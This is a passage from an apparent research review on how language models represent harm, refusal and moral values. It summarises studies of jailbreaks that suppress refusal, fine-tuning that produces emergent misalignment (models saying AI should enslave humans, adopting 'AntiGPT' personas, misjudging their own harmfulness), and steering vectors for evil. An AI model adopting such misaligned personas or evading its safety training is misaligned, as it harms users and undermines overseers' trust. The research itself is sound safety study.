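Experiments on refusal give the clearest case of a model representing something without acting on it. Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, and earlier research found a single direction in their activations that controls whether they do. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether that direction also represents how harmful the request is.

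They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat software adds formatting tokens to mark the end of the user's turn. Removing the formatting tokens made models refuse harmful requests much less often, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms at those tokens.

Zhao and colleagues located two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. When the model wrongly accepted a harmful request, its activations were closer to the harmful cluster at the end of the request, but closer to the harmless cluster by the end of the prompt. When it wrongly refused a harmless request, the activations moved the opposite way. The activations at the end of the request therefore seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, and those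 at the end of the prompt whether the model will refuse it.

Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one at the earlier position gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1, so the two were nearly perpendicular. Steering a harmless request along either direction made the model refuse it, so refusals alone couldn't show what each direction represents. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request, such as one for help with making a cake, could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Steering towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No".

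The second of these results is weak evidence that the model's judgement stayed the same, because "No" is a typical refusal word. In a discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a commenter pointed out that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer, and the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by producing words that express refusal. The first result doesn't have this problem, since steering towards harmfulness moved the answer away from "No".

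Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. A detector built from Qwen2's harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. The harmfulness signal also stayed largely unchanged after models were fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. *HARC* (2026) also finds separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model starts to write.

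Models learn some of this before they are trained to play the Assistant. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that directions from late in pre-training could modestly steer the finished model, though directions from post-training checkpoints worked much better.

A fine-tuned model that recognizes harm and helps anyway resembles the amoralist. But harm is partly a descriptive property. A saint and a sadist can agree that a bomb would injure people and disagree about whether that counts against it, and both would answer "Certainly" to the researchers' question. So Zhao and colleagues showed that models can still know what is *harmful* when they stop refusing, but not whether the models still represent harm as *bad*. They also did not have the models play a villain.

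### Why models play weak villains

One might expect a model that knows what its villain would do to play him well. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. Each model received a character profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A second model then listed every departure from the profile and rated its severity from 1 to 5, and the researchers combined the ratings into a fidelity score.

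| Character | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

Most of the decline comes between flawed characters and egoists, so the models had trouble with selfishness even when the character didn't want to hurt anyone. They also tended to replace scheming with aggression. In one scene, a manipulative fairy queen tries to charm her way into a paranoid king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had them insult and shove each other. GLM-4.6, which scored highest on villains, wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations.

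Yi and colleagues blame safety training. Claude models ranked near the top of a general chatbot leaderboard but in the lower half for villains, and negative traits lost more points on average (3.41) than positive ones (3.16). But the figures for individual traits don't fit this explanation very well. Loyal paragons lost more points (3.43) than cruel villains (3.33), and there is no obvious reason why safety training would discourage loyalty.

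The weak performances could mean that the Assistant persists behind the role, which would agree with the finding that small models use some of the same features when role-playing as when speaking as the Assistant. But a persistent Assistant might be expected to make villains kinder, and these villains were still aggressive. Yi and colleagues suggest that training penalises deceptive language more than generic aggression, which would remove the scheming and leave the anger. But scheming is also harder to write, because the author has to track what each character believes and conceals, so the models may have lacked the skill. Letting them reason before replying didn't help, with villains scoring 2.57 compared with 2.59 without reasoning.

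A better test would ask the same model to explain, as a literary critic, what the queen would do next, and then to play her. If it explained her well but played her poorly, that would show it had the knowledge and failed to use it. Even this test would only measure what the model knows about the villain. A model can represent kindness well and still portray a manipulator clumsily, so low fidelity scores provide almost no evidence about whether it represents the manipulator's acts as bad.

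### Emergent misalignment

A model can also become villainous without being told to play a villain. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Each reply was code with a security flaw, without comment or explanation. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned the same way, the rate was about 50%.

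Neither fine-tuning on secure code nor training a model to comply with harmful requests had this effect. The model trained to comply helped with harmful requests but showed no such broad change, whereas the insecure-code model gave malicious opinions unprompted but still usually refused openly harmful requests. A model's willingness to help with harm can evidently change without a general change in its character, and vice versa.

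Training data can cause misalignment even if it contains no code or advice. Betley and colleagues told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. Its continuations often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They then deleted the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the numbers alone. The resulting models also gave misaligned answers, most often when a question's format resembled the training data.

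The effect doesn't depend on post-training either. After training on insecure code, a base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version did. This comparison is rough. The base model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to place their questions inside a web application, where some answers counted both as insecure code and as misalignment.

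These results show a broad change in behaviour, but they don't show what changed inside the model. The fine-tuned model might now represent cruelty as good. It might instead have switched to playing a character who knows that cruelty is wrong, or have lost some of its ability to keep characters apart.

### The case for a villainous character

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the change inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then steered the model with each of 1,000 features whose activity had risen, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The most effective was the feature for morally questionable characters that Marks and colleagues cite, which Wang's group named the "toxic persona"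 feature. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for deception and manipulation and weakened features for the Assistant's identity. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

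Several of Wang and colleagues' other features concern sarcasm, including one for sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense. Sarcastic bad advice works only if the writer knows what good advice would be, so these features fit the Waluigi argument better than crude imitation does. But they may respond only to a sarcastic tone. The researchers also rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, and in their written reasoning these models sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona or called themselves "AntiGPT". This hints that the models still represented what is good, since a character who thinks of himself as a bad boy is applying the ordinary standard of badness to himself.

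The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Training on secure code for 35 steps reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and the same amount of training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. A few examples about health could hardly have taught the model from scratch not to recommend crime, so the fine-tuned weights must have retained most of what the aligned behaviour required. This is good evidence that the knowledge was still stored, but it doesn't show that the knowledge was active while the model was giving the bad advice.

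### Did the training damage the characters?

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that the training also damages a model's ability to represent distinct characters. They had four models answer a questionnaire about moral views ten times as each of 100 characters. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. A character's answers to the same question also became less consistent. But training on secure code raised GPT-4o's extreme ratings to 48% and caused most of the loss of consistency across the four models. Much of the damage therefore comes from fine-tuning in general.

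They also measured how many directions the characters vary along inside Qwen3-235B, using the participation ratio

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where each λᵢ is the variance along one principal component. If the characters vary equally along four directions, PR is 4²/4 = 4. If all the variance lies along one direction, it is 1. Moving every character the same distance towards evil would leave PR unchanged, so a fall means that the characters have changed relative to one another. In the final layer, PR was 10.5% lower after insecure-code training, a drop about seven percentage points larger than after secure-code training. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the difference was only half a point. Since Costa and Vicente trained one model per condition, the evidence for collapse inside the network is thin.

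Their questionnaire does allow a comparison with ordinary villainy. When the original models played toxic characters, their scores for Care and Fairness fell, but the insecure-code models' scores stayed high when they answered as themselves. This suggests that the insecure-code models hadn't simply switched to the kind of villain that the researchers tested. It doesn't show that they kept their moral views or still cared about other people, because most of them gave high ratings to all the moral values in the questionnaire, not just Care and Fairness.

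### Do misaligned models know that they are misaligned?

A villain who keeps ordinary moral standards should be able to describe himself as bad. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They showed descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system to each fine-tuned model and asked which it resembled. They also counted the questions on which at least one of ten answers was harmful.

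| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical or sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models also differed in which answers they recognised as their own. The one trained on risky financial advice recognised its harmful answers 99% of the time. The insecure-code model recognised its harmless answers 97% of the time but its harmful ones only 14%. Weckauff and colleagues found the same difference, though smaller, in Llama 3.1 70B.

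The models in the first group seem to play villains who know they are villains, but they may have chosen the misaligned descriptions because they agree with them. For example, one description endorses traditional gender roles and calls gender equality unnecessary, and a model could choose it without regarding those views as bad. The researchers also asked the models to rate themselves on scales such as good to evil, which test more directly whether they condemn themselves. The financial model's ratings closely matched its behaviour, while the medical and sports models rated themselves as less misaligned than their behaviour suggested.

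The insecure-code, security and legal models are harder to interpret. They may have kept both the Assistant's standards and its flattering self-description, which would fit with models being generally unreliable at predicting their own behaviour. In a preliminary analysis of activations, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles, so a change in one need not affect the other. When rating how harmful particular answers were, all six models rated harmless answers too high and harmful ones too low. This could reflect a distorted moral standard, or just that uncertain raters tend to choose the middle of a scale.

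### An "evil" direction from a less cautious relative

Safety training can hide a model's ability to play a villain, as well as make its portrayal less convincing. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* reports that researchers couldn't extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in the usual way, because the model refused to write any evil examples to compare with the harmless ones. They instead extracted the vector from a publicly available version fine-tuned to put completing tasks ahead of honesty and consent. When they added this vector to the original model, its answers averaged 61.6 on a scale of evil from 0 to 100.

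The standard deviation was 44.4, close to the maximum of about 48.6 possible with that average, so the answers must have fallen mostly near the two ends of the scale, some very evil and others harmless. Many of the harmless ones may be refusals. The researchers saw written reasoning in which the model noted that it was heading towards harmful content and then turned back.

This is one of the few cases where recognition of harm appears while something is pushing the model towards evil. OpenAI trained the model to consult safety policies in its reasoning, so the recognition may have come from the Assistant reasserting itself, or the model may have been reciting a rule. The researchers didn't compare the vector with random ones of the same length, and they don't claim to have found a unique direction for harmfulness. The transfer shows that the original model can respond to a direction for evil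 that prompting wouldn't reveal, but not whether the steered model represents evil as good.

### Retained knowledge and changed evaluation

The best evidence that moral knowledge survives concerns harm, which models continue to represent after they stop refusing. Models also recover quickly from emergent misalignment, which suggests that knowledge of how to behave well survives in the weights. Evidence that evaluation itself changes comes mainly from preferences: the partial sign flip under the evil persona, and the failure of the Assistant's probe on the fine-tuned sadist. Sturgeon and colleagues found that emergent misalignment raised the truth scores of falsehoods about atrocities, which suggests that such training can also change what a model represents as true. Role-play scores and questionnaires can't show whether a model's evaluation has changed, because a villain that knows it is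 doing wrong may write the same lines as one that believes it is doing right.

Both could also be true of one model, if its direction for "this hurts people" stays fixed while its direction for "this appeals to the current character" reverses for a sadist. None of these studies measured both directions in the same model playing the same villain. An experiment that did so should also train a third probe on judgements of right and wrong in cases where wrongness and harm differ, such as a painful operation that saves a life or a broken promise that hurts nobody. If that probe's scores stayed the same when the preference scores reversed, the model would be representing the villain's acts as wrong while writing a character who wants to do them.

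## Do value representations change with the wording and language of a question?

Changes much smaller than turning the Assistant into a villain, such as asking a question in Chinese instead of English, can also alter a model's moral judgements. If a value representation changed its meaning with every translation, it would be unlikely to keep its meaning when the model plays a different character.

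### How answers can change while the direction stays the same

Three things can vary separately: the answer a model gives, the direction along which its activations distinguish good acts from bad ones, and the effect of steering along that direction. In the wallet example, a third option is to return the wallet but keep a little of the cash as a reward. Suppose the Assistant approves of an act whenever the probe from that example, w = (1, −1, 0), scores it above zero, and that asking in Chinese adds (1, 0, 5) to every activation.

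| Act | English activation | Score | Chinese activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return everything | (3, 1, 4) | +2 | (4, 1, 9) | +3 |
| Keep a reward | (2, 2.5, 4) | −0.5 | (3, 2.5, 9) | +0.5 |
| Keep everything | (1, 3, 4) | −2 | (2, 3, 9) | −1 |

The model's answer about the reward is unfavourable in English and favourable in Chinese. But the added numbers cancel out in the subtraction, as the pirate's did, so the direction is the same in both languages and only the starting point differs. Steering can still have unequal effects, because raising the reward's score by one point would change the English answer but not the Chinese one, which is already favourable. A model could also give identical answers in two languages while using different directions. Researchers who record only the answers can't tell whether the directions are the same.

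### The same questions in six languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 13 open-weight models moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They translated two English benchmarks and one Chinese benchmark into the other languages. A fourth benchmark, UNIMORAL, already had judgements from speakers of each language. They scored the models' agreement with the human judgements using F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1. On UNIMORAL, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Even on the Chinese benchmark, the models scored slightly higher in English than in Chinese, and highest in Russian.

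A low score in Hindi could mean that the model expresses different values in Hindi, or just that it understands Hindi less well. The written explanations varied less than the judgements. When a second model classified Qwen-3.5-27B's explanations, utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences, was the most prominent kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duty came first. This doesn't show that the languages share a value direction, because a model's explanation may not describe the computation that produced its answer.

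The models also didn't seem to adopt the morality of the people who speak each language. Farid and colleagues tested whether the UNIMORAL annotators' own scores on moral foundations theory's five concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) predicted the models' choices. Care scores didn't predict the choices in any of the six languages, and in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of the five scores did.

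### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

When a model judges a story differently in Chinese than in English, the cause could be the language of the story or the language the model reasons in. Most tests change both at once. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) varied them independently, using 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese benchmark. In one dilemma, wealthy parents won't support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

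The table shows how often Ernie-4.5, a Chinese model, judged the Reddit posters to be in the wrong.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Chinese story | 57.4% | 30.9% |

An ordinary test would compare 54.9% with 30.9% and find a drop of 24 points without explaining it. The other two cells supply the explanation. Let Y(s, r) be the rate for story language s and reasoning language r, with E for English and C for Chinese. Then

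reasoning effect = ½ ( |Y(E,C) − Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) − Y(C,E)| )

story effect = ½ ( |Y(C,E) − Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) − Y(E,C)| )

For Ernie, almost all of the drop comes from the instruction to reason in Chinese. The reasoning effect is (21.2 + 26.5)/2, or about 24 points, and the story effect is (2.5 + 2.8)/2, or about 3.

Nine of the thirteen models completed all four conditions. Li and colleagues report that the reasoning language had an average effect of 7.16 percentage points on the Reddit dilemmas, compared with 3.46 for the story language. On the Chinese dilemmas, the effects were 6.88 and 3.34 points. They describe this in their abstract as twice the variance, but the figures are average shifts. Applying the formulas to the rates they list for each model gives 11.3 and 7.2 points on the Reddit dilemmas, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese ones. The reasoning language has the larger effect in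 both calculations, but "about twice" is only a rough summary.

These averages also hide many changes in individual verdicts. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing either the story's language or the reasoning language reversed about 18% of verdicts. The story's language has a smaller effect on the overall rate because more of its reversals cancel out. For some models, mixing languages itself affected the verdicts. Grok-4 condemned 34.4% of posters when everything was in English and 28.8% when everything was in Chinese, but around half in both conditions that mixed the two.

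To see what changed, the researchers had several models rate each story for considerations such as care, loyalty and authority, then used a regression to predict the verdicts from these ratings. The models' baseline harshness shifted with the language, but the ranking of the considerations stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.88. Li and colleagues call this calibration drift rather than value drift. The wallet table shows a similar pattern, in which the starting point moves but the direction stays the same, though the regression describes verdicts rather than activations. Some explanations also appealed to different considerations depending on the language. In one story, the poster asks relatives who are staying in the house to stop showering together. The English verdict called the rule unnecessary, while the Chinese one cited a homeowner's right to set rules.

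### Can a Chinese value vector steer English answers?

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, examined the models' internals. They used a language model to generate dilemmas in Chinese about twelve values, including harmony, freedom, patriotism and integrity. Human reviewers removed the weaker ones, leaving 14,400. Translations into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish brought the total to 86,400. Each dilemma offers one action that upholds the value and another that sacrifices it.

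The models rated how closely the first action resembled their own choice, from 0 to 4. In one dilemma, a county governor can push ahead with a tourist development that may damage wildlife habitats, on the grounds that local governments should be free to choose their own path. Mistral-7B rated this action 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian.

For each value, the researchers took the difference in means at every layer, scaled it to length 1 and steered with it:

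v = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖

h′ = h + αv

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the averages for actions that uphold and sacrifice the value, h is the activation before steering, and α sets the steering strength. They used α = 1 because ratings fell sharply above that. They steered only the half of the layers where the two averages were furthest apart, and only when h already had a cosine similarity of more than 0.1 with v.

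The table shows Mistral-7B's average ratings, rescaled to 100.

| Language | Before steering | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.55 | +19.85 |
| Japanese | 79.55 | +10.21 |
| English | 88.06 | +3.50 |
| Russian | 91.36 | +1.82 |

Steering reduced the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages from about 28 points to 10. We would expect this if the languages had different starting points along a shared direction. It could also be a ceiling effect, since a score of 91 has little room to rise.

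Xu and colleagues tested this more directly by using vectors from the Chinese dilemmas to steer answers in five other languages. Ratings rose in all five, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the languages partly share value representations. Han and colleagues' intrinsic and prompted vectors, which were derived from English, had also shifted questionnaire answers in several languages.

As with the OLMo trait vectors, a similar effect in each language doesn't prove that the model uses the same direction in every language. A stricter test would be to extract a direction from each language separately and check whether a probe trained on one language gives accurate scores in the others.

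The vectors may also partly represent "option A", because option A upholds the value in every dilemma. That association would transfer easily between languages. The letter can't explain everything, since the method also improved free-form answers on FLAMES, a safety benchmark without lettered options. But FLAMES is in Chinese, so the letter may still have helped the vectors transfer to other languages.

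### From one questionnaire to another

A value direction should also work when the questions change but the language doesn't. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 14 models. The researchers built directions for the five moral foundations from short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as someone mocking a stranger, and then used them to steer the models while they answered a standard moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted steadily as expected when steering increased. The directions therefore represent more than the wording of the original descriptions. They exist in base models too, so they don't depend on training the Assistant.

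The researchers then subtracted the average activation for authority from the average for care and steered the models along the resulting direction. They scored the models on a different questionnaire, based on Schwartz's values, and on a question about political ideology. Moral psychology predicts that steering towards care should raise values such as benevolence and lower values such as tradition and conformity. They tested six outcomes in each of 14 models, and the outcome moved as predicted in 76% of the 84 tests.

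That is better than the 50% expected by chance, but the result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers counted any movement in the right direction, however small, and two of the six outcomes are combinations of the others. The failures were also concentrated in a few models. The base version of Mistral-7B moved the wrong way on every outcome, while its post-trained version moved the right way on all of them.

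On political ideology, only four of the 14 models moved as predicted. The post-trained Qwen2.5 models didn't move at all, possibly because developers train models not to state a political position. If so, the same direction would affect some questions and not others because of how the model has learned to handle them. The lack of an effect then wouldn't mean the value representation is missing.

### When the wording changes the facts

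Some changes of wording *should* affect a moral judgement. Most people would find it more tempting to break the law for their own child than for a stranger. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models in English on changes like this. They took 302 dilemmas, such as whether to kill a gang's leader when that is the only way to save its hostages, and varied them by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with people close to the decision-maker.

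Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. The size of the shift didn't depend on how willing a model had been to break it beforehand, so the added context again has a roughly constant effect. Models usually responded most to the stated benefits, whereas the 132 people in a small survey responded most to personal closeness.

The researchers also extracted a direction for each kind of context in Llama-3.1-8B. They compared activations for the original and altered dilemmas, giving more weight to dilemmas where the change had made the model more willing to break the rule. Subtracting the direction while the model answered could cancel the effect of the added context, and adding it strengthened the effect.

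This direction could represent a fact, such as the involvement of family, and how that fact influences the choice, so it is easy to mistake for a value direction. A model with a completely fixed value concept should still judge two situations differently if only one of them puts the decision-maker's children at risk. Context sensitivity would be evidence against a stable concept only if the judgement changed while all the morally relevant facts stayed the same.

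### Does the question format explain the results?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, show that models' judgements change with irrelevant details of a question's format. They gave five models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

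They also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o's choices produced a ranking when it had to favour one country's lives over another's, but it chose "no preference" for every pair when they added that option. GPT-4o may have no preference and rank countries only when it has to, or it may have a slight preference that training has taught it not to express. We can't tell which from its answers, but comparing the countries' scores on a preference vector might help.

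Khan and colleagues don't go as far as calling such surveys fundamentally invalid. Their objection applies most strongly to claims about how much a model supports a value, such as Mistral's score of 63.55 in Chinese. It applies less when researchers keep the format fixed and change one other thing. It applies least to Sauter and Schirmer, because they averaged over three ways of asking each question and both orders of the options. But they didn't test whether adding morally irrelevant details has a similar effect.

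The English-Chinese result held up less completely when Li and colleagues replaced their translations with ones from Google Translate. The reasoning language still had the larger effect (7.8 points against 3.4), but the drop in condemnation from all-English to all-Chinese shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. That change wasn't statistically significant, but it is a reason to be cautious about a shift of a few points in one model. The study also didn't test paraphrases of a story within one language, so we don't know how many of the reversed verdicts are due to language rather than to any change of wording.

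Steering studies compare a model's answers to the same question with and without the vector, so a bias in the question affects both answers equally. A vector could still appear to change a value by making the model give higher ratings in general. This is a concern for Xu and colleagues, whose main measure rises whenever the model gives higher ratings. Yu and colleagues largely avoided it on the Schwartz questionnaire, where they adjusted for each model's average rating and predicted that some values would rise while others fell.

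### Does a language act like a persona?

A prompt in Chinese might bring out a different character, like an instruction to be a mathematician. The strongest evidence comes from an unintended feature of Li and colleagues' design. Their instruction to reason in a language begins by telling the model that it is a native speaker, so it changes the character as well as the language. Ernie often didn't follow the part about which language to reason in. On the Chinese versions of the dilemmas from the Chinese benchmark, it never reasoned in English, even when told to. Yet it condemned 43.6% of the posters under that instruction, compared with 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese and 45.1% when both story and reasoning were meant to be in English. Being told it was a native English speaker may have been enough to change its verdicts, although the short explanation attached to each verdict could still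 have been in English.

The researchers tried to separate the two by telling models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would use in English. This led to 12% to 33% fewer verdicts that differed from the English ones, which the researchers take as evidence that persona explains only part of the effect. But the test used just 30 stories and three models, and the reductions for Qwen and Claude are so small that they probably amount to one story each. Changing the story's language reversed many verdicts even when the instruction stayed the same, which is better evidence against a pure persona explanation.

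Farid and colleagues found that models don't reproduce the values of each language's speakers. This is weaker evidence against the idea that models adopt a different persona in each language than it appears, because a persona can be inaccurate. A model playing a pirate draws on stories about pirates, and a model playing a Hindi speaker might draw on an equally unreliable stereotype.

If a language acts as a persona, its effect is mild. The evil persona partly reversed the preference scores of harmful and benign tasks, whereas the Chinese-derived vectors pushed ratings the same way in every language tested. None of these studies asked questions in Chinese without any instruction about identity, measured the model's position on the Assistant Axis, and applied a preference probe trained only in English, which would be a useful next test.

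How much we can learn about characters from the cross-language results depends on whether the model is still the Assistant when it speaks Chinese. If it is, a direction that works in both languages is compatible with all three hypotheses, because they differ only about other characters. A shared direction would count against separate value concepts only if the language changes the character.

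## What happens to value representations over a long conversation?

A conversation can change the character a model plays even when no one has told it to play one. Each reply becomes part of the text the model continues, so after agreeing with a mystical claim ten times, the model is writing the next line of a character who believes it. A probe trained on single questions may then give misleading scores. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by asking a model the same questions at different points in a conversation.

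### Scoring both answers to a question

The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. That made "Yes" correct as often as "No", so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "Yes". Generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, have answers that no conversation should affect. Conversation-relevant questions are about whatever the model has been discussing, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

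They didn't wait to see which answer the model would choose. They added each question to the conversation twice, once with "Yes" as the model's reply and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer itself. Their probe was a logistic regression, which converts a linear score, φ, into a probability:

P(the answer is factual) = 1 / (1 + e^(−φ))

A score of 0 means 50% and a score of +2 means about 88%. They trained the probe on 90% of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing. To summarise a set of questions, they added up the gaps between the two answers' scores:

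margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question qᵢ and aᵢ⁻ is the non-factual one. In the table's example, the scores are invented and the factual answer to both questions is "No".

| Question | "No" / "Yes" before | Gap | "No" / "Yes" after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | +3 / −2 | +5 | +2 / −2 | +4 |
| Do you experience qualia? | +2 / −1 | +3 | −2 / +1 | −3 |
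| Margin | | +8 | | +1 |

The margin is still positive after the conversation even though one of the two questions has reversed, so the researchers calculated it separately for generic and conversation-relevant questions. The margin also doesn't change when the scores of both answers shift equally. This matters because one of their conversations lowered the scores of both factual and non-factual answers.

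### What opposite day changes

On opposite day, the margins of the factuality probe and the ethics probe both became negative. In Gemma 3 27B, the instruction alone weakened the factuality probe's separation of true from false answers. The two inverted examples, one of which places America's largest companies in Antarctica, then reversed it. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 11.8%, so its answers reversed along with the probe's scores. Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern with more noise.

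To find a direction that tracks truth rather than the expected reply, the researchers trained a new factuality probe on generic questions from both ordinary and opposite-day contexts, always labeled by the real facts. A direction that tracked the expected reply would get the opposite-day examples wrong. The new probe could still separate true from false, so Gemma still represents the real answer to some extent, even when it is supposed to give the opposite one.

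On opposite day, Gemma might also represent which acts are really good, but the experiment can't show whether it does because it didn't include an ethics probe trained in the same way. All of the longer conversations tested factuality, not ethics.

### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The first of these conversations was part of a published exchange about whether a model is conscious. In the second, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ends up calling itself a god. The new probe continued to separate true from false answers to generic questions throughout both conversations. On questions about consciousness or chakras, however, the margin became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way, as its accuracy shows:

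| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

The "factual" answer about a model's consciousness is disputable, which is one reason the researchers included the chakras conversation. A developer who checked the probe on general facts halfway through either conversation would have concluded that it still worked.

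These results make the contrast with the Darwin study by Sturgeon and colleagues harder to explain. The small number of Darwin's false beliefs can't fully explain why the truth scores barely moved, because the chakras conversation also affected particular beliefs, and their scores reversed. Another possible explanation is that playing Darwin is openly a performance, whereas in these conversations the model speaks under its own name. The studies also used different models and probes.

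### A change of role or a change of belief?

In both conversations, the researchers replayed a script and presented one side of it as Gemma's own, changing the name in it to Gemma's. When they repeated the consciousness conversation live, with Gemma writing its own replies to nearly the same user messages, the scores changed in much the same way. Processing the replies was evidently enough to change the scores, whether or not Gemma had written them.

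In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. Gemma's scores flipped each time it switched sides, which is hard to explain as a lasting change of belief. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing at that moment, while its underlying knowledge stays the same. Their conclusion resembles the character-relative hypothesis, but it concerns truth rather than goodness.

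Stories changed the model's scores far less than the conversations did. After Gemma had apparently written a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, its scores for related questions hardly moved. They moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model also called Gemma. So the topic alone doesn't explain the reversals.

Changing the role again only partly reversed the effect. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a turn in which the user reveals that it was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The scores for chakra questions moved a long way back towards the truth, but the margin didn't become positive. The margin for generic questions also shrank, although the model still answered about 95% of them correctly. The researchers speculate that playing a critic of its own work makes the model less confident in general.

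The reversals were strong in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma and somewhat weaker in the 12-billion version. The 4-billion version showed little change, perhaps because it is worse at using a long context. If the trend continues, larger models would be more affected, but the evidence comes from only three sizes of one model family.

### Steering can reverse too

The researchers measured activations after the answer was already in the text, so they couldn't test whether those activations influence the answer. They built a separate direction, from activations just before the answer, that predicted whether the model would say "Yes". With no preceding conversation, steering along this direction made "Yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, it made "No" more likely. After the consciousness conversation, steering had roughly the same effect as it did with no conversation.

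A developer therefore can't assume that an intervention tested in short prompts, or even in one long conversation, will work the same way in another conversation. But the experiment provides little evidence about what the factuality scores do, since it used a different direction at a different position. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that asking the question may change the model's role. They also tested only a few conversations and didn't identify the mechanism behind the changes.

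### Tracking values turn by turn

Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, probed values directly. They trained a linear probe to score text for each of Schwartz's ten values, using three collections of text with value labels. They then ran ten-turn conversations in which one model played the user and another the assistant. Five scenarios set self-direction against security, and five set universalism against power. After each reply, they calculated

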